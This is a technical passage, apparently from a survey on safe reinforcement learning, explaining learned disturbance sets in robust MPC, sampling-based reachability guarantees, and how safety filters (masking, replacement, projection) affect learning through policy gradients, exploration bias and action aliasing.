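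A linear program finds that reward for all states at once. It needs no discount factor, unlike an earlier method whose computed boundary moved when the discount factor changed. In the reported tests, the linear program's solving time also grew more slowly with the number of states than the earlier method's.

The effect of allowing some risk depended on the system. For a simulated cart with position and velocity limits, K_α was barely larger than K_1. For an inverted pendulum, K_α approached twice the size of K_1 as α fell towards 0.4.

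The method doesn't remove the need for bounded noise. Their proof shows that in the long run the system either fails or reaches K_1, so the probability of lasting safety is the probability of reaching K_1. If K_1 is empty, as it is in a corridor with Gaussian gusts, that probability is zero from every starting state. Omidi and colleagues clamp their normal noise at one standard deviation for the cart and 0.75 for the pendulum, which alters 32 and 45 per cent of the draws.

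The numerical results are also less exact than the theorem. The cart's grid has 161 × 161 states and 81 actions, and Omidi and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from 100 simulations per state and action. An outcome with a probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 simulations, so a computed value of 1 doesn't prove that a state is safe with probability one.

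### Learning the range from data

Often the designer doesn't know the distribution, only the transitions recorded so far. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, Zanon and Gros start from the condition that safety requires. Let X̂+(s, a, θ) be the one-step support according to a model with parameters θ. It has to contain the true one:

X+(s, a) ⊆ X̂+(s, a, θ) for all s and a.

Nobody can check this directly, because the true support is unknown. The version based on samples requires only that the model account for every recorded transition:

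s_{k+1} ∈ X̂+(s_k, a_k, θ) for all k in the data.

To describe the gap between the two conditions, Zanon and Gros define χ(θ) as the largest probability, over all states and actions, that the next state falls outside the modelled set. The true condition holds if χ(θ) = 0. They then define

η(D) = P[ χ(θ) = 0 | D ],

the probability, given the data D, that the model leaves out nothing. They call a policy η-safe if it respects the limits on all the reachable sets that the model predicts. If robust MPC has a solution at the start, the probability that the real system ever breaks a limit is at most 1 − η(D).

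They also state that unless the modelled set is the whole state space, no finite data set can make η equal to 1 without further assumptions about the system, because an unseen transition always remains possible.

If gusts are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the last of n + 1 gusts is equally likely to have any rank, so it is the smallest or the largest with probability 2/(n + 1). After 199 gusts, the next one therefore has a 1 per cent chance of falling outside the range seen so far. If the designer widens the range after every such gust, new extremes become rarer but don't stop. About 4.6 more are expected between the 200th and the 2,000th gust.

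This chance isn't the same as 1 − η. The range of finitely many draws from a continuous distribution always misses some of the distribution at the ends, so if W is exactly that range, η is zero and the bound on violations is uninformative. W must extend beyond the data by an amount that depends on assumptions the data can't confirm. Zanon and Gros say that η is difficult to compute in general, and they give no value for it in their examples. It doesn't give the operator a number, but it is useful for stating what a guarantee depends on.

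### How learning respects the data

Learning also changes the parameters, and an update that lowers the cost might shrink W too far. Gros and Zanon prevent this by adding the sample condition to the gradient step. An ordinary step with step size t is θ = θ_old − t∇J, which is also the solution of

minimise ½‖θ − θ_old‖² + t ∇J · (θ − θ_old).

The safe step solves the same problem subject to

s_{k+1} − F_0(s_k, a_k, θ) ∈ W for every recorded transition,

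where F_0 is the nominal model. Suppose the largest gust recorded on the cart is 0.17. If an ordinary step would lower the upper end of W from 0.2 to 0.15, the safe step stops at 0.17.

The controller must also still have a plan from its current state under the new parameters. Zanon and Gros suggest making the update only if such a plan exists, shortening the step until one does, or adding this requirement to the update problem.

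Traditional set-membership identification estimates sets like W from recorded transitions and usually aims for the smallest set that fits the data. Zanon and Gros instead learn the set that gives the lowest cost. That set may be larger overall, provided it is tight in the directions where the margins affect the task.

The safe step has one condition for each recorded transition, so the problem grows for as long as the machine runs. Zanon and Gros reduce the data in two stages. With a fixed linear model, they store only the residual

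w_k = s_{k+1} − (A s_k + B a_k + b),

instead of two states and an action. They then keep only the corners of the residuals' convex hull, because a convex W that contains the corners contains everything between them. For the cart, two numbers are enough, the smallest and the largest residual. In more dimensions, a small linear program tests whether a new residual w lies inside the hull:

minimise z_1 + … + z_m subject to w = z_1w_1 + … + z_mw_m and every z_i ≥ 0,

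where w_1, …, w_m are the stored corners. If the hull contains the origin, w lies inside exactly when the minimum is at most 1. Zanon and Gros prove that no smaller selection of residuals preserves all the information about which sets W are allowed. The number of corners can still grow without limit.

This compression fails if learning changes A or B, because each residual then moves by an amount that depends on its state and action. Suppose the cart's data contain residuals of −0.2 and 0.2 from coasting and 0.05 from full acceleration. The program discards the 0.05. Learning then lowers the assumed strength of the motor from 1 to 0.8, which raises the discarded residual to 0.25. A W from −0.2 to 0.2 no longer contains all the residuals, but it passes the check because the program kept only the first two. Changing only the constant b causes no such problem, because it shifts all the residuals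 equally.

A designer can therefore either keep all the original transitions or keep the model fixed. Zanon and Gros suggest a compromise for future work, which is to use a fixed model for safety and other, possibly nonlinear, models to predict costs.

### When a disturbance falls outside W

Sooner or later a residual may fall outside W. If W consists of the points with M_i w ≤ m_i for each side i, Zanon and Gros immediately move the sides outwards:

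m_i ← max(m_i, M_i w_k).

The larger W requires larger margins, which may leave the controller with no valid plan. Suppose the cart at p = 4 and v = 2 takes its highest safe action, −1/15, and is hit by a gust of 0.25. With W extended to ±0.25, the worst-case position four steps after the start is 10.3 even under full braking, so no plan is valid.

Zanon and Gros therefore soften the state limits with slack variables, as in predictive filters, and use a penalty large enough to leave the solution unchanged whenever a valid plan exists. They keep the action limits hard because a motor can't exceed its maximum force.

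The soft constraints keep the controller running but don't restore the guarantee. In the example, the cart brakes fully and hits the wall only if the next gusts are strong too. Zanon and Gros expect safety to return quickly in most cases because W adjusts at once, but a single escape may be enough to cause a collision.

*Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) instead describes a controller that resizes W as it runs, using violations as feedback to keep their average rate below a chosen level. W doesn't need to contain the disturbances with any particular probability, but performance depends strongly on how fast W adapts. Like the recovery guarantee described earlier, this guarantee suits constraints that can tolerate occasional violations, such as a temperature limit, but not constraints that must never be violated, such as avoiding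 a wall.

### Two simulations

Zanon and Gros first tested their method on a system much like the cart, with position and velocity limited to ±1, the action limited to ±10 and a horizon of 20 steps. The true disturbance set was an octagon, but W could have only four sides, so it could not fit the octagon closely everywhere. The target position started at −1, moved to +1 at step 25 and returned to −1 after step 120. Both targets lie on a position limit, so any unnecessary margin reduces performance.

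The learning algorithm ran for 200 steps without exploration. It first fitted W closely to the lower-left part of the octagon. At step 34, the tightened upper position limit began to constrain the cart, and the algorithm started fitting the opposite side instead. This reduced the long-run position margin by about 0.019. When the algorithm could also change the feedback gain K, it reduced the margins further and improved performance.

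The argument about ranks also works in two dimensions. A new residual falls outside the convex hull of the others exactly when it is a corner of the hull of them all. The hull of the 200 residuals had 28 corners, so the next residual has a chance of roughly 28/200, or 14 per cent, of falling outside. A four-sided W, with sides in fixed directions moved out just far enough to contain the data, is determined by at most four residuals. It is more cautious than the hull, but the corresponding chance is only about 2 per cent.

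The second simulation was a nonlinear evaporation process with two states, a concentration between 25 and 100 and a pressure between 40 and 80. The feed concentration, feed flow and two temperatures varied at random, with the feed concentration uniformly distributed between 4.5 and 5.5. Without disturbances, the cheapest operating point has a concentration of exactly 25, the bottom of its range, so the controller has to keep some distance from that point.

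The controller again used a linear model. Learning adjusted the cost function, W and K over 10,000 samples, and the parameters had settled by the end. W grew overall but fitted the upper-left part of the data more closely. This and the change in K moved the terminal set closer to the lowest-cost operating point.

Both examples show that learning can shift caution to where it reduces performance least. They are weaker tests of safety under unknown disturbances, because their random inputs were designed to be bounded.

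### What extra assumptions buy

Guarantees are still possible under additional assumptions, and smoothness is a common one. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) estimates disturbances by applying no input near the system's resting point and recording the next state. If the dynamics change by at most L per unit of distance and the state is within ε of that point, each estimate is wrong by at most Lε. This bounds the error in estimates of disturbances that have occurred. To bound the size of disturbances that haven't, the method needs a separate assumption about the true support.

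A related assumption bounds the unknown function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which limits how irregular the function can be. Error bounds for Gaussian processes often rely on this assumption. Measurements at some states then limit the function's values at the states in between, so finite data can give a bound that holds everywhere with high probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that their filter could in principle be extended to such models. The designer still has to supply the bound on the norm, and data alone can't verify it.

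The designer may also know a set that certainly contains every disturbance but is so large that it makes the controller too cautious. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) starts from such a set and uses a linear program to rescale it in different directions as data arrive. Since the learned set may be too small, the method guarantees only with some probability that the controller will keep finding a plan.

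### Guarantees from sampling

Other methods skip the model and estimate the reachable set from samples. The designer draws starting states and disturbances at random, runs the system, and fits a set to the states it reaches. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three ways to certify such a set. The usual guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − β, a new state falls outside the set with probability at most ε.

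- Scenario optimisation finds the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains the samples. The guarantee depends on the number of samples and the number of parameters that describe the shape.
- The holdout method takes a finished set and counts how many fresh samples fall outside it.
- Conformal prediction gives each fresh sample a score for how far out it lies, then resizes the set so that it contains a chosen share of the scores.

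The standard conformal guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn. With 99 calibration samples and a target of 95 per cent, the true coverage has a mean of 95 per cent and a standard deviation of about 2 points, and it falls below the target for 44 per cent of calibration sets. A stricter version holds for the set actually drawn, at a confidence level the designer chooses. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) provides this stricter guarantee for a method that also estimates the model from data, whereas several earlier conformal methods for reachability and planning offered only the average guarantee.

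The formulas give the following sample sizes for missing at most 1 per cent of new states.

| Method | Samples needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, standard | 99 | At most 1% outside, on average over calibration sets |
| Conformal, for the calibration set drawn | 299 | At most 1% outside, with 95% confidence |
| Holdout, with no sample outside | 299, plus the data used to build the set | At most 1% outside, with 95% confidence |
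| Scenario optimisation, for an interval | 473 | At most 1% outside, with 95% confidence |

Scenario optimisation needs more samples here because it also uses them to build the set. Dietrich and colleagues show that scenario optimisation can give the same set as conformal prediction if it discards the outermost samples and the designer matches the settings. They also correct the earlier mistake of counting the failures first and then using that count as the conformal error rate, which must be fixed in advance. This correction makes the conformal bound looser than the holdout bound.

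All three methods need independent samples from one fixed distribution. A learning controller's samples aren't independent, because each state depends on the one before, and their distribution shifts because every policy update changes which states the system visits. A certificate for one policy therefore doesn't automatically apply after an update. The designer can repeat the sampling after each update, but many repetitions bring back the problem of accumulating risk.

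### Missing a little probability or missing a whole region

A set that contains 99 per cent of the probability may still exclude distant states, which may be the dangerous ones. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask what it takes for every reachable state to lie within a distance r of a sample. Balls of radius r around the samples would then contain the whole reachable set, giving the outer approximation that safety requires.

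In one dimension, bounding the disturbances from data requires an assumption that rules out thin tails. Suppose every stretch of length 0.01 within the gusts' true range has a probability of at least 2.5 per cent. After observing 199 independent gusts, the designer extends the observed range by 0.01 at each end and uses the result as the disturbance set W. W can miss part of the true range only if no gust fell in the last 0.01 at one end. The probability of that is at most 2 × 0.975^199, or 1.3 per cent, so the designer can be at least 98.7 per cent confident that W contains every possible gust.

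Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for systems in any number of dimensions n, with random starting states and no disturbances. They assume that the set of starting states has no thin spikes, that every part of it has a minimum sampling density, and that the dynamics are smooth with constant L. After a time T, the dynamics can have stretched small gaps between samples by a factor of up to e^{LT}. The number of samples needed then grows roughly as

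(e^{LT} R / r)^n,

where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set.

They also prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate. Any method that uses independent samples needs at least that many for some system that meets the assumptions. With r = R/20, a 1 per cent chance of failure, uniform sampling and almost no stretching, about 94,000 samples are always enough in two dimensions, and the lower bound is about 200. In six dimensions, the figures are about 9 trillion and 2 million. If the dynamics double the gaps, both six-dimensional figures rise at least 64-fold.

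The lower bound is for the hardest systems, so a particular machine may need far fewer samples. It also doesn't cover methods that choose each new starting state based on earlier results. Liu and colleagues tested one such method on a simulated robot arm with several links. The method covered the reachable set better with the same number of samples, but the number needed still rose steeply with the dimension.

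## What happens when a learning agent is confined to the safe set?

A test for safe actions does not determine what the controller should do when the learner proposes an unsafe one. Any action that passes the test is safe, but the choice among these actions affects what data the learner collects, how it explores, and whether it learns the best safe policy.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the existing methods by what they do to the learner's action.

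- Masking lets the learner choose only from the safe actions.
- Replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action, either a random one or the backup policy's.
- Projection applies the safe action nearest to the proposal.

Masking is easiest with a short list of actions. The controller tests each one, sets the probabilities of the unsafe ones to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the full range of actions onto the safe range. For the cart at p = 4 and v = 2, the full range is [−1, 1] and the safe action set is [−1, −1/15], so the learner's output a becomes

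−1 + (7/15)(a + 1).

Both ranges are supposed to be boxes with the same centre. The cart doesn't meet this condition, because no interval centred on 0 fits inside its safe set, but the formula still works. With more than one action variable, the safe set may be far from box-shaped, and a box inside it then excludes many safe actions.

The methods treat the same proposals very differently. If an untrained learner proposes all actions between −1 and 1 equally often, 53 per cent of its proposals are unsafe.

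| Method | Applied action for a proposal of 0.5 | Applied actions for the untrained learner |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | −0.3 | Spread evenly over the safe set |
| Random replacement | Any safe action | Spread evenly over the safe set |
| Replacement with full braking | −1 | Exactly −1 in 53% of steps |
| Projection | −1/15 | Exactly −1/15 in 53% of steps |

Projection changes the agent's proposed action as little as possible, but it takes the system to the edge of safety. If the cart applies −1/15 and the worst gust follows, full braking is the only safe action at the next step. If the cart brakes fully instead, the same gust leaves every action up to 1/3 safe.

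In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, the safe set quickly became very small when the agent proposed a few unsafe actions in a row, and small numerical errors could make the projection problem unsolvable. They suggest projecting to a point inside the safe set, at a distance from the boundary that the learner could adjust.

### A benchmark from 2022

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor in place. The quadrotor moved in a vertical plane and had six state variables, two action variables and a bounded random disturbance. The researchers computed a robust control invariant set in advance, and all the methods used it to test actions.

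The experiments combined each method with five learning algorithms, using ten random seeds per combination. The algorithms were DQN, which chooses from a list of actions; TD3 and SAC, which use continuous actions; and two versions of PPO, one for each kind of action. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data its current policy has just produced. The others are off-policy, so they can also learn from older data.

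The designer must also decide what the learner records when the filter changes an action. The learner can record either the action it proposed or the one the system executed, together with the resulting reward and next state. A third option is to record the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes it.

All the filtered learners stayed within the limits during training, while the unfiltered ones still violated them after their performance levelled off. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward. The table gives results from 30 test episodes after training. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the brackets show how often the filter changed the action.

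| Algorithm | Projection | Projection with penalty | Random replacement | Random replacement with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| SAC | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |

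DQN scored between −0.05 and −0.09 with every version of the two methods. On the quadrotor, masking scored −0.16 with TD3, better than any other safe method, but only −0.43 with continuous PPO.

Replacement clearly did better for SAC, where the standard deviations were about 0.01. For PPO they were often 0.1 or more, so some of those differences may be noise. Both tasks also have their target well inside the safe set, so a replacement that pushes the system away from the limits may help it reach the target. Projection might do better in a task whose best operating point lies on a limit, like the evaporation process in the last section.

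Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacing unsafe actions with a backup action and adding a penalty, a simple method that performed well. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or an MPC scheme to build on. They acknowledge that two simple tasks are not enough to settle the question.

### Why the nearest safe action may not be the best

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It then chooses the action with the lowest value. One way to make it safe is to find the best action without regard to safety and project it onto S(s). Gros and colleagues show that the projected action can be suboptimal even if Q is exactly right for every safe action.

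Suppose that in some state there are two action variables, the safety limit is u1 ≤ 1, and

Q(u1, u2) = (u1 − 2)² + (u1 − 2)u2 + u2².

The lowest cost is 0, at (2, 0). Projection replaces this action with the nearest safe one, (1, 0), which has a cost of 1. But when u1 = 1, the cost is 1 − u2 + u2², which is lowest at u2 = 0.5, so the best safe action is (1, 0.5), with a cost of 0.75. Projection does not find it because it changes u1 but leaves u2 at the value that was best for u1 = 2.

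Projection does no harm if Q increases equally fast in every direction from its minimum, because the nearest safe action then also has the lowest Q of any safe action. It is also harmless for a single action variable if Q is convex and the safe actions form an interval, as they do for the cart. The loss comes from interactions between action variables or from a Q with several local minima.

The remedy is to minimise Q directly over the safe set S(s). Gros and colleagues prove that this gives the best safe policy if Q is correct for all safe actions. A better safe policy would have to choose, in at least one state, a safe action whose Q-value is below the minimum over all safe actions, which is impossible.

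The learner must apply the same restriction when it estimates Q, because the future actions have to be safe too:

Q(s, a) = L(s, a) + γ E[ min Q(s+, a') over a' in S(s+) ].

If the learner used the unrestricted minimum, it would value the state in the example at 0 instead of 0.75. It would then steer towards states that have low values only if the controller takes forbidden actions. SARSA, a variant of Q-learning, doesn't need to restrict the minimum to safe actions, because it updates Q with the action the controller chooses next, which is already safe.

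Another reason to search for the minimum only within S(s) is that a safe learner collects no data outside it, so its estimates there are extrapolations. An unrestricted search may pick an action only because its estimate is too low.

With a short list of actions, the remedy is the same as masking and adds almost no computation beyond the safety tests. With continuous actions, it can be harder than projection. Projecting onto a polytope is a quadratic program, but a Q-function represented by a neural network can have many local minima. Gros and colleagues suggest robust MPC as an alternative, since its optimiser can minimise a learned cost and enforce the safety constraints in one problem.

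### Correcting the policy gradient

In policy gradient methods, the gradient of the expected cost for a deterministic policy π with parameters θ is

E[ ∇π ∇A ],

where ∇π is the rate at which the parameters move the action, and ∇A is the rate at which the cost changes with the action. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a once instead of following the policy. If the controller projects the proposed action π to a safe action π⊥, changing the parameters affects the cost only through π⊥. The learner therefore needs the derivative of π⊥.

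Gros and colleagues derive it from the conditions for the nearest safe point. The derivation is short when S(s) is a polytope. Suppose the nearest safe point to an unsafe proposal lies on the sides Cu = d. Let the columns of N be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions parallel to all of these sides.

1. After a small change dπ in the proposal, the projected action stays on the same sides. It can only move along them, so dπ⊥ = Nn for some vector n.
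2. The line from π to its nearest safe point is perpendicular to the sides, both before and after the change. Therefore Nᵀ(dπ⊥ − dπ) = 0.
3. Because NᵀN is the identity matrix, n = Nᵀdπ, and so dπ⊥ = NNᵀdπ.

The correct gradient is E[∇π M ∇A], where the matrix M = NNᵀ removes the blocked directions. In the example with u1 ≤ 1, M keeps changes in u2 and removes changes in u1. If the proposal is inside the safe set, M is the identity matrix, so the gradient is unchanged.

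For curved limits, the formula becomes M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ, where H accounts for the curvature. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal lies at distance 2 from its centre, moving the proposal slightly sideways moves the applied action half as far.

Leaving out M can make the learner update the policy in the wrong direction. For example, with the same cost as before, suppose a policy with a single parameter θ proposes (2 + θ, −θ). At θ = 0, the controller applies (1, 0), where the cost changes at a rate of −2 with u1 and −1 with u2.

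Without the correction, the learner computes a gradient of (−2)(1) + (−1)(−1) = −1 and raises θ. It stops at θ = 1, where the applied action is (1, −1) and the cost has risen from 1 to 3. With the correction, the u1 term disappears, so the gradient is +1. The learner lowers θ to −0.5 and reaches (1, 0.5), the best safe action.

### Random policies

A stochastic policy draws a proposal u_s at random, and the controller projects it to a safe action u. Suppose the proposals for the cart at p = 4 and v = 2 are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. About 75 per cent of them exceed −1/15, and the controller projects all of these to exactly −1/15. The applied action therefore has no ordinary probability density, which is a problem because the standard gradient formula uses the logarithm of that density.

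Gros and colleagues prove that the learner can use the density of the proposal instead:

∇J = E[ ∇log π(u_s | s) A⊥(s, u) ].

The logarithm uses the proposal u_s, while the advantage A⊥ uses the action the controller applied and assumes that projection continues afterwards. The learner needs no matrix M because its random proposals already give it data on how changes in them affect the cost after projection.

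Putting the applied action into both places is a mistake. ∇log π averages zero over the proposed actions, so a constant error in the advantage cancels out. In the cart example, the derivative of log π with respect to the mean averages about −8 over the applied actions, so the same error biases the gradient.

The 2022 benchmark shows a similar effect. When discrete PPO with random replacement recorded the executed actions instead of the proposals, its reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter intervened in 82 per cent of steps instead of 2 per cent. SAC's reward was −0.15 either way. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

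Gros and colleagues tested their formula on a simulated system whose state had to stay inside the unit circle. A robust MPC scheme with a horizon of 10 steps projected the proposed actions, and learning improved the policy's performance. They didn't run the standard formula for comparison, so the test doesn't show how much difference the correct formula makes.

The safety margins in this test are also questionable. As printed, they covered the noise, which was at most 0.1, but not the model's error. The model rotated the state by 25 degrees per step and enlarged it by 10 per cent, while the real system rotated it by 20 degrees without enlarging it. For a state on the circle, this gives an error of about 0.14 per step.

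### Exploring next to a limit

The learner explores by adding small deviations to the policy's actions. Near the edge of the safe set, the safe deviations lie mostly on one side of the policy's action. Gros and Zanon show that this distorts the estimate of ∇A.

Suppose the cart's policy chooses exactly −1/15, and the learner adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half of the draws would make the action unsafe, so the controller projects those actions back to −1/15. This shifts the mean of the exploration noise from zero to −0.04 and reduces its standard deviation to 0.058.

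Off-centre deviations matter because the learner usually estimates the advantage as a straight line through zero, w·e, after subtracting an estimate of the cost of following the policy. Suppose that cost estimate is 0.05 too low. The slope w is still right if the deviations are centred on zero, because the error affects both sides equally, but it is wrong if they all lie on one side. In the cart example, it is wrong by 0.4. Fitting w·(e − c) instead, where c is the mean deviation, removes this slope error.

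The squeezing gives too little weight to states near a limit. Suppose one parameter sets the action in two equally common states. In one, exploration is unrestricted and the cost changes with the action at a rate of −1. In the other, the policy is at its limit and the rate is +2. The average rate is +0.5, so the learner should lower the action.

But if the learner fits one slope to both states, each state's weight in the fit is proportional to the variance of its exploration. The state at the limit has 34 per cent of the other's variance, and the fitted slope is about −0.24. The learner therefore raises the action, even though it has corrected the mean.

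Gros and Zanon correct both distortions by fitting the advantage in the form

Â(s, a) = wᵀ ∇π M (a − π(s) − c).

Here M is the inverse of the exploration's covariance, up to a constant factor, rather than the matrix used for projection. It restores the proper weight of directions in which exploration was squeezed. The estimated gradient provably becomes exact as the noise shrinks, provided c and M approach the true mean and inverse covariance quickly enough.

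Estimating c and M by sampling would require solving the controller's optimisation problem many times in every state, so Gros and Zanon use derivatives instead. They explore by adding a random term dᵀa to the MPC objective, where a is the first action. The constraints stay in place, so every solution is still safe. They also replace the hard limits with a smooth barrier of strength τ, because otherwise the solution has kinks where a limit starts to bind.

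Let g(d) be the resulting action, G its derivative at d = 0, and νR the covariance of d, where ν sets the size of the noise and R its shape. Then

c = (ν/2) Σ_ij R_ij ∂²g/∂d_i∂d_j

M = (G R Gᵀ)⁻¹.

The paper's formula for c omits the factor ν, which appears in the proof and is necessary for the result.

Suppose the barrier is applied to one action variable and the controller minimises half the squared distance to a target, with τ = 0.01 as in the simulations of Gros and Zanon. If the target is exactly on the limit, the action stays 0.1 away from it and half of the noise reaches the action, so M = 4 for R = 1. If the target is one unit beyond the limit, less than 1 per cent of the noise reaches the action and M is about 10,600. As τ approaches zero, exploration in this direction disappears and the inverse no longer exists.

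Losing this direction does no harm if learning adjusts only the cost function of the MPC scheme. The parameters then can't move the action past the limit, so the learner doesn't need to know what would happen beyond it. But if learning also adjusts the model or the constraints, it can move the limit itself. For the cart, a smaller disturbance set W would allow weaker braking, and exploration can't show how that would affect the cost. The gradient may then be wrong, and Gros and Zanon recommend keeping τ above zero.

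Their method must solve the optimisation problem twice per step, once for the policy and once for the exploratory action. They did not establish how large the error would be without the corrections. The two-state example shows that the error can reverse the direction of learning, but the example was constructed to produce that result. In a task where the policy is rarely near a limit, the error may be too small to justify the extra computation.

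### A filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of combining projection with a learner that has a separate critic, a function that estimates the long-run value of actions. In the first, the designer treats the projection as part of the environment, so the learner can propose any action and the critic learns to estimate its value with the projection's effect included. In the second, the designer makes the projection the last layer of the policy and calculates gradients through it, as with the matrix M.

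Putting the filter in the environment leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and preserves any guarantees it has. Building the filter into the policy gives the learner exact information about how the filter responds to the actions it proposes, but requires a differentiable projection and extra computation for every update.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, both approaches have the same optimal value functions. The approaches differ in how easily the learner finds the optimum. The main obstacle is what they call action aliasing, where the filter maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. On the cart at p = 4 and v = 2, all proposals from −1/15 to 1 lead to the same action and so have the same consequences.

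If the filter is part of the policy, aliasing affects the gradient directly. The rank of the matrix M drops by one for each independent limit that the projected action touches. The cart has only one action variable, so M is zero whenever the proposed action is unsafe, and those states contribute nothing to the gradient.

A correct gradient can therefore leave the learner stuck. Suppose the limit is u ≤ 1, the cost is (u − 0.5)², and the policy currently proposes 2. The controller applies 1, and small changes in the proposal don't change that, so the true gradient is zero even though the best action, 0.5, is safe. The uncorrected gradient is +1, which would bring the proposal back toward the safe range, so the bias that did harm in the earlier example would help here.

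With the filter in the environment, an exact critic would be just as flat for unsafe proposals. But a learned critic is a smooth approximation fitted to data from both sides of the limit, so it may still have some slope just beyond it. Random proposals also help if some of them are safe, because the agent can learn from those whether harder braking would be better. If the cart's proposals have a standard deviation of 0.1, about a quarter are safe when their mean is 0, but practically none are when it is 0.5.

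### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to penalize the distance between the proposed and applied actions. In the example with the cost (u − 0.5)², a penalty of β times this distance gives the objective a slope of β for every proposal above 1. The learner follows this slope back to 1 and can then descend to 0.5. A constant penalty for each correction is less informative because it adds the same amount for every unsafe proposal, which leaves the objective flat above 1.

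Experiments support a penalty that grows with the correction. Markgraf and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Markgraf and Althoff in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none. They also report that Bejarano and co-workers confirmed this in 2025 in tests on real quadrotors. In the 2022 benchmark, a constant penalty had already improved performance on average.

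This penalty avoids the drawback of the penalties for constraint violations discussed at the start, because the filter prevents violations whatever the penalty is. It also doesn't change the best achievable result, provided the learner can represent a policy that proposes the filtered actions itself. Such a policy has the same effect as one that relies on the filter, but it incurs no penalty. A policy with only a few parameters may have to propose some unsafe actions to do well elsewhere, and a large penalty would then reduce its performance.

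When the filter is part of the policy, researchers usually add a term to the policy's loss function and leave the reward unchanged. Some make this term proportional to the constraint violation, others to the distance between the proposed action and the safe one. Another method updates the policy twice, first for the unsafe proposal with a penalty and then for the safe action. Markgraf and colleagues propose a new penalty-based remedy closer to the usual one for filters in the environment.

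In their experiments, which included deterministic and random policies and state-dependent limits, aliasing did more harm when the filter was in the policy. With suitable remedies, putting the filter in the policy matched or outperformed the improved version with the filter in the environment across a range of tasks. A designer who wants to use a standard algorithm unmodified should therefore put the filter in the environment and add a proportional penalty. Building the filter into the policy is worth trying if the extra computation is acceptable and a remedy for aliasing is included.

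### When filtering costs no performance

In 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that a sufficiently permissive safety filter doesn't reduce the performance a learner can eventually reach. In the Q-learning example, though, projection raised the cost from 0.75 to 1.

As noted earlier, restricting a learner to the exact S(s) rules out no safe policy. Suppose the filter leaves every action in S(s) unchanged and replaces all others with safe ones, and treat it as part of the environment. Safe policies then keep their cost, and every other policy has the same effect as some safe policy, because the system only receives safe actions. The lowest cost with the filter is therefore the lowest cost of any safe policy. This holds whether the filter replaces an unsafe action by projection, with a backup action or with a random safe action.

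The Q-learning example doesn't meet these conditions, because its Q-function gives (2, 0) the cost of applying (2, 0), although the filter applies (1, 0) instead. If the learner records its proposals with the costs that follow, it finds that proposing (2, 0) costs 1 and proposing (2, 0.5) costs 0.75. The minimum over all proposals then leads to the best safe action. Krasowski and colleagues attribute to Gros and colleagues the claim that Q-learning needs no change if the learner records its proposals. This claim is correct for a Q-function learned in this way, but Gros and colleagues concluded otherwise about projecting the minimum of an ordinary Q-function.

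Even with aliasing, the best filtered policy is as good as the best safe policy, but a gradient method that starts where the objective is flat may never find it. The argument also requires that the filter's response to a proposed action depend only on the current state, or that the learner know whatever else it depends on. A predictive safety filter that falls back on a stored plan can respond differently to the same proposal in the same state, so the learner would also need information about the plan.

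In practice, the most important condition is that the filter accept every safe action. A filter built on an inner approximation accepts only some of them, so the learner can do no better than the best policy that uses only accepted actions. For the cart at p = 4 and v = 2, the tube with the strong feedback gain certified no action above −0.3. If the best safe action is −0.1, the filter rejects it, and the learner won't find it however long it trains.
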